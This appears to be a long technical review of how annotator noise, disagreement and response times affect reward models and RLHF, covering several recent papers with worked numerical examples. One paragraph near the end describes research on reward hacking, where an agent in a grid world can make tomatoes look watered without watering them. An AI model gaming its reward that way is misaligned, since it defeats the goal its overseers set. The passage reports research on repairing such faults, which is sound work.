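If people had to break ties, their votes might also favour one side. Under the ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer without memories 41.9% of the time and the answer with memories 38.7% of the time, and the other 19.4% were ties. If the ties were split evenly, the answer without memories would still win, by 51.6% to 48.4%. But if 60% of them went to the answer with memories, perhaps because it seemed friendlier, it would win by 50.3% to 49.7%.

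A tie doesn't show why a person chose it. "About the same" could mean that both answers were excellent, or that the person didn't care or couldn't decide. The study had no "impossible to compare" option like the one Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors.

The researchers excluded ties and slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which reduced 821 judgements to 291. This removed votes that people seem less likely to repeat, but it also removed the evidence that many answers are nearly equal. A reward model needs that evidence if its score gaps are to mean anything. *ResponseRank* also discards ties, but suggests that they could serve as examples of small reward differences.

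### Hesitation and disagreement

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators reach a choice by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over each word to read it. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each of 300 people judged ten pairs. Three people judged each pair, and nobody judged the same pair twice. The software randomised which answer appeared on which side, and people had to choose one.

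The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two options chosen about equally often, this means two annotators disagreed on roughly 37% of pairs. All three agreed on about 44%, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

The measure of persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the difference between this figure and the rate at which annotators contradict themselves. Using the rates from the memory study, τ would be about 0.1 if annotators contradict themselves 32% of the time, and about 0.4 if they do so 16% of the time. These are only rough estimates, because the figures being combined come from different people, questions and pairs, but their range shows how much τ depends on details such as how a retest treats ties.

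The reading records give indirect evidence about where the disagreement came from. Annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word) and moved between the prompt and the answers slightly more often. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which happened in 18% of all trials. This hesitation fits better with close calls than with disagreement that came only from firm and opposite tastes, which would give people no obvious reason to hesitate. A confusing prompt could also make people both slow and divided.

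Carelessness does not explain the pattern very well either. People who disagreed had read 57% of the words, and people who agreed had read 58%. Re-reading was more common among those who agreed. People most often returned to the answer they went on to choose, as if to check it, and skipped more of the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues warn that annotators who stop reading early may miss relevant information. If the only error in a long answer is in its last paragraph, several annotators could agree because they all missed it.

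All these differences are small. A 7% gap in reading speed may be real across thousands of trials, but we can't tell much from it about whether a particular vote was a guess. De Langis and colleagues suggest combining reading patterns with demographic data. Repeating some of the pairs would be a more direct check, because it would show whether the annotators who hesitated were also the ones who changed their minds.

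### What a decision time adds

Psychologists have a model that connects hesitation to the reward gap. In the drift-diffusion model, an annotator gathers evidence about two answers until she has enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves at random, but drifts towards A at a speed equal to the reward gap d. She chooses A if it reaches a barrier at h, and B if it reaches −h. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these two consequences:

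P(A over B) = σ(2h · d)

mean decision time = h · tanh(h · d) / d, or h² when d = 0.

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2h). Here the noise is a fluctuation within one person while she decides. Unlike the earlier accounts of the error, this one also predicts how long a choice takes. With a barrier of 1, the predictions are as follows.

| Reward gap | Share choosing A | Mean decision time | Comparisons needed without times, relative to with times |
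|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the share choosing A rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the decision time halves. A researcher who sees only the votes therefore needs a very large number of them to tell the two gaps apart. The last column follows from Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for the error in large samples, applied to pairs that all have the same gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a system that chooses its own questions, finding that response times help a lot when preferences are strong but add little when they are weak.

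With a barrier of 1, the average vote (+1 for A, −1 for B) divided by the average decision time equals the reward gap. At a gap of 2, for instance, the average vote is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482. Sawarni and colleagues build a training loss on this relation, designed so that small errors in predicting the times have only a second-order effect on the estimated reward.

Response times can also separate a cautious annotator from a hasty one. Suppose two people each choose A 88% of the time. The first has a gap of 1 and a barrier of 1 and takes 0.76 units of time on average, while the second has a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 2 and takes 3.05. The second person prefers A less strongly but takes more care. However, the standard model fixes the randomness of the evidence at 1, so it doesn't distinguish someone who values two answers almost equally from someone who finds them hard to compare.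 Both will have a small drift.

An older theorem, which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer published in 2021, requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose the gap between a person's utilities for A and B varies from one occasion to the next, with any distribution, and she answers faster when the gap is larger in either direction. If, for every time limit, she chose A within that limit at least as often as B, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's.

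If A is chosen before a given time, the momentary gap was above some threshold δ, and if B is chosen before that time, the gap was below −δ. So if A is always at least as likely as B to have been chosen by any given time, gaps above δ are at least as likely as gaps below −δ, for every δ. The average gap is the difference between these two probabilities, added up over all values of δ, so it cannot be negative.

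The same argument works for a group, provided that everyone converts gaps into times in the same way. In the earlier example of a tied vote, half the annotators valued an option at +3 relative to its rival and half at −1. Those at +3 answer first, so the option takes an early lead and is never behind. We can therefore infer from the times, but not from the votes, that it has the higher average. This doesn't always work. In the earlier case with 40% of annotators at +4 and 60% at −2, A has the higher average, but the theorem can't be used to show it because A leads early and then loses the final count.

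### Times from real annotators

The theory has done better in simulations than with real annotators. Sawarni and colleagues generated all their response times from the drift-diffusion model, including those for real image pairs. For these pairs, they used an existing reward model in place of people. Their method had smaller errors than training on choices alone, but they assumed the link between response time and preference that a developer would want to test.

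*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that faster answers mean stronger preferences within a suitable group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The method performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref. The researchers compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times and grouped the texts by length, but still concluded that response time was not a useful signal in this dataset. They suspect the annotation form was the cause, because it also asked for reasons and separate ratings, which lengthened the recorded times. When they instead ranked pairs by how much each pair's four annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench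 2, a test of reward models, rose by three percentage points. Ranking pairs by the preference strength that annotators reported raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The main objection to using response times is that long texts and slow readers also produce slow answers. In PreferRead, items ranged from 52 to 825 words, including the prompt. At 315 milliseconds per word, reading everything takes about 16 seconds for the shortest item and 260 seconds for the longest. Disagreement was associated with a 7% slowdown, which is much smaller than this sixteenfold difference in reading time.

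Comparing response times only within the same annotator controls for differences in usual speed, and grouping texts by length controls for part of the reading time. Neither helps if a person stops to answer the phone or reads slowly because the subject is unfamiliar. Short clips or pictures are more promising because people take them in quickly and may spend most of the remaining time deciding.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

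A single AI judge is a useful contrast because its judgements involve no differences between people. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three language models three times each, with ties allowed, on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The prompts and settings stayed the same, so the order of the answers did too. They also ran the models on SummaC, where the judge classifies a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The first two columns of figures show the agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The others show the share of summaries it classified correctly, with the consistent and inconsistent groups weighted equally.

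| Judge | Own runs, MT-Bench | Own runs, SummaC | Correct, one run | Correct, sampling off | Correct, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

On MT-Bench, different human judges agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.48, which is higher than Llama 3.1's agreement with itself. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons, so pairs of its runs matched at most 74% of the time on average.

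These contradictions come from random sampling as the model writes, so a judge can look divided without any clash of values. This doesn't show that human inconsistency has a similar cause, or that people would be as inconsistent as the models. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that we can't tell how bad the models' figures are until researchers measure how consistent human judges are.

SummaC has correct answers, and a majority vote over three runs was more accurate on it than a single run, so some of the variation between runs was error. With sampling turned off, a model gives the same verdict every time, but it was slightly less accurate than with sampling on. A developer who selected judges only for consistency would therefore prefer the less accurate setting.

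Reversing the order of the answers tests whether a judge's choice depends on their position. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 judged 291 pairs in both orders and chose the same answer 77.7% of the time. When its choices matched, it agreed with the user in 60.2% of cases, only slightly more than the 58.1% on all pairs with one order. The judge could therefore be quite consistent and still predict the user's preferences poorly.

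### How many repeats an average utility needs

Rerunning an AI judge costs much less than asking a person the same question many times. The number of repeats needed depends on what a researcher wants to know. Two votes per annotator are enough to estimate persistent disagreement, but estimating the average reward gap takes more. A developer would need that average to weigh how strongly each side feels.

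Suppose that everyone has a noise scale of 1 and that repeated votes are independent. As before, let m be an annotator's average vote, counting A as +1 and B as −1. In the logistic model m = tanh(d/2), where d is her reward gap. Turning this around gives

d = 2 · (m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + …).

One vote from each annotator lets a researcher estimate the average of m. The product of three votes by the same person averages m³, and the product of five averages m⁵, so each further pair of votes adds another term, the next odd power of m. With only two votes per person, a researcher can also estimate the average of m², which measures how far people are from indifference but not which side has the stronger preferences.

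The next table adds up the available terms for two populations with an unlimited number of annotators. The first is the earlier half-and-half mixture of annotators who like detail and those who like brevity. The second is also a half-and-half mixture, but its gaps are half as large.

| Votes per annotator on the same pair | Gaps of +4 and −2 (true average 1) | Gaps of +2 and −1 (true average 0.5) |
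|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Five votes are enough to estimate the average gap to within 10% in the second population, but 29 are needed in the first. Strong preferences cause the error because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, and recruiting more annotators does not fix this. Other ways of weighting the votes can get closer with fewer repeats. However, no fixed number of repeats is enough for every population, because two populations can match in all the averages that can be estimated from that many votes and still have different average gaps.

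A person asked about the same two poems 29 times would not give independent answers. Response times could replace some of the repeats if the drift-diffusion model held and everyone had the same barrier. In the first population, dividing the average vote by the average decision time and converting to the table's units gives 0.33 from one vote per person. This is nearly as good as three votes per person, but only a third of the true average, because annotators with weaker preferences take longer to decide and so count for more.

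## How the reading changes what a model learns

The sign of a reward gap determines which answer RLHF teaches a chatbot to favour, and its size determines how strongly. A developer who misreads the noise can get either one wrong. Getting the size wrong is often harmless, but getting the sign wrong teaches the chatbot to favour the worse answer.

### When the reward scale matters

RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the KL coefficient, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. If the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the trained model writes A 88% of the time. If the annotators are twice as noisy as the developer assumes, every fitted reward gap is half as large, and the figure drops to 73%. Lowering β to 0.25 corrects the error on every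 prompt. Developers who adjust β until the model behaves well will therefore correct the error even if they don't know about it.

No single β can correct errors that differ between prompts. The next table shows two prompts, each with an average gap of 1. On the first, all annotators share that gap. On the second, half the annotators like detail (+4) and half like brevity (−2), as in the earlier example.

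| Prompt | Average gap | Fitted gap | Chatbot writes A, β = 0.5 | Chatbot writes A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gap | 1 | 1 | 88% | 99.995% |
| Detail against brevity | 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |

If β is low enough for the second prompt, the model almost never produces B on the first. The same thing happens under the error reading if the second prompt is just five times as hard to judge. But if the second prompt's annotators agree with each other and care little which answer they get, a gap of 0.2 and a result of 60% are both correct.

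### One vote share, two verdicts

Suppose 70% of annotators have a gap of +1 between A and B, the other 30% have a gap of −4, and everyone's noise scale is 1. The first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so A gets 51.7% of the votes. A reward model fits a gap of +0.07, but the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5.

If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, RLHF produces a chatbot that writes A 67% of the time, whereas training on the true average would produce one that writes A less than 1% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a family of such cases in which the harm has no limit. If the minority's gap were −40, A would still get 51.2% of the votes, even though the average gap would be −11.3.

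The same 51.7% could also come from error. If all annotators share a gap of +1 but have a noise scale of 14.6, their votes split the same way, so the developer fits the same gap and trains the same chatbot. This time the chatbot moves in the right direction but not far enough, and a lower β would help. The direction is right because these errors are symmetric. If most annotators overlook the same factual mistake, as in the bicycle pedal example, the fitted gap has the wrong sign under the error reading too.

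Collecting more votes makes the developer more certain whether the noise is error or disagreement. Counting half the ties as wins, A comes out ahead 63% of the time with 100 votes and 99.97% of the time with 10,000. The added certainty is helpful if the noise is error but harmful if it is disagreement.

### Who counts for more in training

Siththaranjan and colleagues described what ordinary training does to divided tastes as a Borda count. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a weighted average of people. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features and that the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to

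the average over people of v × w,

where w stands for a person's feature weights and v for the variance of her choices, averaged over pairs. If she chooses A with probability p, the variance on that pair is p(1 − p). It is 0.197 for someone with a gap of +1 and 0.018 for someone with a gap of −4. Training therefore gives more weight to people who waver than to people who are sure.

Averaging over many pairs weakens the effect, because even people with strong tastes waver when two answers are nearly alike. For example, if the answers differ in a single feature and that difference has a standard deviation of 1, v is 0.207 for a person with a weight of +1 and 0.091 for a person with a weight of −4. If 70% of people are the first kind and 30% the second, the two groups contribute 0.145 and −0.109 (share × weight × v). The fitted weight is therefore positive, although the average weight is −0.5.

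In the formula Aouad and colleagues give, the people with the strongest preferences still count, although the paper states that training ignores them in the limit. As w grows, v shrinks in proportion, so their product levels off, at about 0.40 in this example. Someone who cares a thousand times as much as a person with a weight of 1 counts for about twice as much.

### Following the majority instead

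Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator that changes only the loss. The logistic loss penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one, whereas the new loss counts every wrongly predicted vote equally. A model minimises it by giving the higher score to the majority's choice in each pair.

This produces the right order if people's gaps lie symmetrically around the average gap. If the average is zero, then for every person with a gap of +2 there is another with −2, and their chances of choosing A add up to one, so the vote is tied. Adding the same amount to everyone's gap raises everyone's chance of choosing A. So A has a majority exactly when its average gap is positive. The usual mixed logit with normally distributed weights meets the symmetry condition, and so do the annotators with gaps of +4 and −2.

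Ordinary training also follows the majority when it can fit each pair separately. It goes wrong when a few weights have to fit many pairs, even if tastes are symmetric. In a counterexample from the paper, whose two features we can read as accuracy and brevity, half the people give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But the second half have weaker tastes and choose less consistently, so ordinary training gives their choices more influence, and brevity gets a weight 23% as large as accuracy's.

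Suppose A is more accurate by 0.2 and B is briefer by 1. The average gap favours A by 0.2, and 54% of people choose A. The trained model still scores B higher, whereas the sign estimator would score A higher given enough votes.

This method also has drawbacks. A loss that only counts mistakes has no slope for training to follow, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve and make the curve steeper as training proceeds. The steepness takes the place of 1/s in the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't measure anything about the annotators. The method's proven error bound also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes, compared with four times under the square-root rate usual in statistics.

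### A test with simulated people

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average preference they knew. They chose 200 "digital twins", profiles of real Americans based on interviews of about 500 questions each. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each profile and recorded its probability of choosing one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted feature weights to each twin and treated these weights as the truth, and the symmetry condition did not hold in this population.

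After training on 200,000 simulated votes, the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights was 63° for ordinary training and 41° for the sign estimator, where 90° would mean no relation. The learned model disagreed with the average preference on 11.6% of pairs with ordinary training and 8.2% with the sign estimator. That is a 29% reduction, although the paper's text gives it as 40%.

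The angles overstate the problem. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 63° would produce disagreement on 35% of pairs, so much of the error must involve combinations of features that seldom differ between answers. The twins also disagreed only mildly, with two of them typically differing by about 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing A on a random pair. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the twins' tastes by twelve, disagreement with the average preference rose to 18.2% for ordinary training and 11.2% for the sign estimator.

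They also tried a method that tracks who cast each vote, sorts people into groups and fits a reward model to each group. Two groups gave better results than ordinary training, but three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator did better than all of these. Its results are encouraging for such a small change to the loss, but one language model simulated all 200 people, so the test cannot show how asymmetric real people's tastes are.

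The sign estimator fails in the 70–30 example because the gaps are asymmetric around their average. The majority's gap is 1.5 above the average and the minority's is 3.5 below it. Since 51.7% choose A, the estimator scores A higher, as ordinary training does, and the average person is worse off.

### Whether consistent people care more

In that example, the case against ordinary training depends on the minority's gap of −4, which votes alone cannot establish. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone has the same noise scale, which implies that a person who hardly ever chooses A dislikes it strongly. If noise scales differ, she may dislike A only mildly but judge carefully.

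| Minority's gap | Minority's noise scale | Minority's votes for A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 1.8% | −0.5 |
| −2.33 | 0.58 | 1.8% | 0 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 1.8% | +0.4 |

Ordinary training got the sign right in the last row. This is the econometricians' problem of taste and scale again, and a chatbot's behaviour now depends on the answer. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the minority is equally consistent in all three rows.

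Aouad and colleagues justify aiming for the average with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society treats everyone alike and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. Adding up those utilities also requires a way to convert one person's units into another's. Setting everyone's noise scale to 1 provides one, but it measures each person's utility in units of their own inconsistency, so an annotator who halved her inconsistency by reading more carefully would double her influence on the average.

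### How much average utility can be lost

Granting a common noise scale, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a chatbot trained on votes can fall short of the best one. They let each person's utility for an answer range from 0 to 1 and define distortion as

average utility of the best chatbot / average utility of the trained chatbot,

in the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that training may forfeit half the achievable utility.

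They prove that when each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/(2s)) · (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s)),

where s is the noise scale as a share of the utility range.

| Noise scale s | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 20% |

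The guarantee gets better as annotators get noisier, because a noisy annotator shows how strong her preference is by how often she picks the answer she likes less. When s is large, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of gaps, so the vote share rises almost in proportion to the average gap. When s is small, everyone votes consistently for one side, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

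*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) restates the argument with two straight lines. A curve shows A's lead in the vote (the share choosing A minus the share choosing B) against a gap from 0 to 1. The curve lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line joining its ends. The bound is the ratio of the two lines' slopes. At s = 0.2, the tangent has a slope of 2.5 and the other line has a slope of 0.987, so the bound is 2.53.

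Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) attains this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no rival mixture beats in a majority of comparisons. When annotators are precise, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as large, even without a KL limit tying the chatbot to its starting model. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially as s shrinks, and it can be unbounded even at a fixed s if the developer draws the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues say the results also bear on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley-Terry model to votes by very different users.

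These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may be far from them. A method that attains the bound can still make the mistake. To fit the 70–30 example into their framework, we can set the noise scale to 0.25 and assume that the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, while the majority values A at 0.25 and B at 0. B then has an average utility of 0.30, and A has 0.175. NLHF also picks A, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons. The resulting distortion is 1.7, within the bound of 2.1 at this noise scale.

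### When the noise really is error

If all annotators want the same thing and the developer only needs to know which answer is better, noise has no such benefit and only raises the number of labels the developer has to buy. If each vote is right 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. Doubling the noise scale lowers the accuracy of each vote to 75%, and the developer then needs 19 votes to reach 99%.

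*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests how this works when the labels fall on different pairs. A large reward model supplied all the labels, and the researchers trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of them. Each small model then picked answers, which the large model scored. Without noise, the gain in reward grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. If it followed that rule exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise the gain by 40%.

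With Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the gain followed the same kind of curve, which explained about 95% of the variation instead of 99%. The researchers suggest that the fit is looser because more labels are needed for the noise to average out, but they did not measure this. Their theorem supports this explanation under idealised conditions. If a developer compares every pair among m answers once and ranks the answers by their share of wins, each share averages m − 1 votes. As m grows, the reward lost by choosing the answer with the most wins, instead of the truly best one, shrinks to zero. Because a single reward model stood in for all the annotators, the simulation contained no minority whose preferences averaging could override.

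Some methods are more sensitive to error than others. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that uses comparisons to learn corrections to a faulty reward function written by a person. The method mostly leaves the reward alone where the written function agrees with the annotator, and tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour where they disagree. The researchers varied the noise in a small grid world where an agent should water tomatoes but can reach a spot where all of them merely look watered.

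This design probably helps explain why doubling the noise scale hurt. The method treats a wrong label on a pair that the written function ranks correctly as a fault to repair, so it penalises good behaviour. The researchers tested extra noise only in this environment. If the odd labels had come from people with different goals, the same repairs would have been attempts to satisfy incompatible wishes.

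### Denoising, personalising or asking

A developer facing a split vote can try to clean the labels, serve different people differently, or change the question. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) study a simple form of cleaning that replaces all the votes on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. They prove that a reward model trained on these labels gives the highest score to the answer that a majority prefers to every other answer, if such an answer exists.

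Ordinary training on the full vote shares doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier Borda count example, it ranked B first although A beat both rivals. Training on majority labels would put A first.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF works well in practice partly because developers usually collect only one label per pair, so it already follows the majority of the recorded labels. But if a different person judges each pair in the Borda example, A and B each have only a 36% chance of winning both of their comparisons. Majority labels also make every pair unanimous, so the votes on a pair no longer limit its fitted gap.

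Brodkey and colleagues take the opposite approach and personalise the chatbot, since providers often know something about a user from her settings or earlier conversations. Their method, GLHF, uses one comparison per user and a list of groups, which may overlap, to train a single chatbot that takes group membership into account. With enough data, it gives every group the guarantee that NLHF gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to taste, the worst-case guarantee does not improve.

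In a test of GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person simulated from the ratings, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. That group therefore got 93% instead of 78% of the utility that the best single mixture of coffees would have given it. The theoretical guarantee is weak without far more data. Even with 10,000 users, two answers and two groups, it allows a rival answer to win 71% of comparisons within a group that makes up 30% of users.

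The next table uses the 51.7% vote to show how much utility each policy loses if the developer has misread the noise. Values are average utility relative to giving everyone B. In the "tastes differ" column, 70% of users have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −4. In the "annotators err" column, everyone has a gap of +1 and the noise scale is 14.6. The developer has 10,000 votes, and each group has 100 members. Where tastes differ, members of a group share the same taste.

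| Policy | Tastes differ | Annotators err |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the overall majority's choice | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Each group gets its own majority's choice | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Each user gets what she chose once | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Denoising when tastes differ loses 1.20 compared with serving each group separately. Personalising when annotators err loses 0.37, because 100 votes are too few to average out so much noise. The developer would be catering to differences that don't exist, and about 37 of the 100 groups would get the worse answer by chance.

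Asking a clarifying question helps when a split comes from an unclear prompt. Suppose the 70% and the 30% are users who mean different things by the same words. A chatbot that asks which meaning they intend can give each of them the right answer, for an average of 0.70 minus the annoyance of being asked. If there was nothing to clarify, the question only annoys the user. Asking unnecessarily is usually the least harmful of the three mistakes, though the annoyance adds up if the chatbot asks every time.

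Changing the instructions for annotators is riskier, as Kraus and Kroll's example of television violence showed. A rule that short answers are better would produce near-unanimous votes, which would hide the preferences of people who still like detail. Clearer instructions also won't do much for annotators who are tired or don't know the subject.

A developer can find out which column of the table applies by asking the same annotators again. They would contradict themselves 29% of the time if tastes differ and 50% if they err. But this check doesn't determine how large the losses are. If the minority has a gap of −1 and a noise scale of 0.25, the votes and contradictions stay the same, but giving everyone A yields an average of 0.40 instead of −0.50. Wrongly denoising then loses 0.30, less than the 0.37 lost by wrongly personalising.
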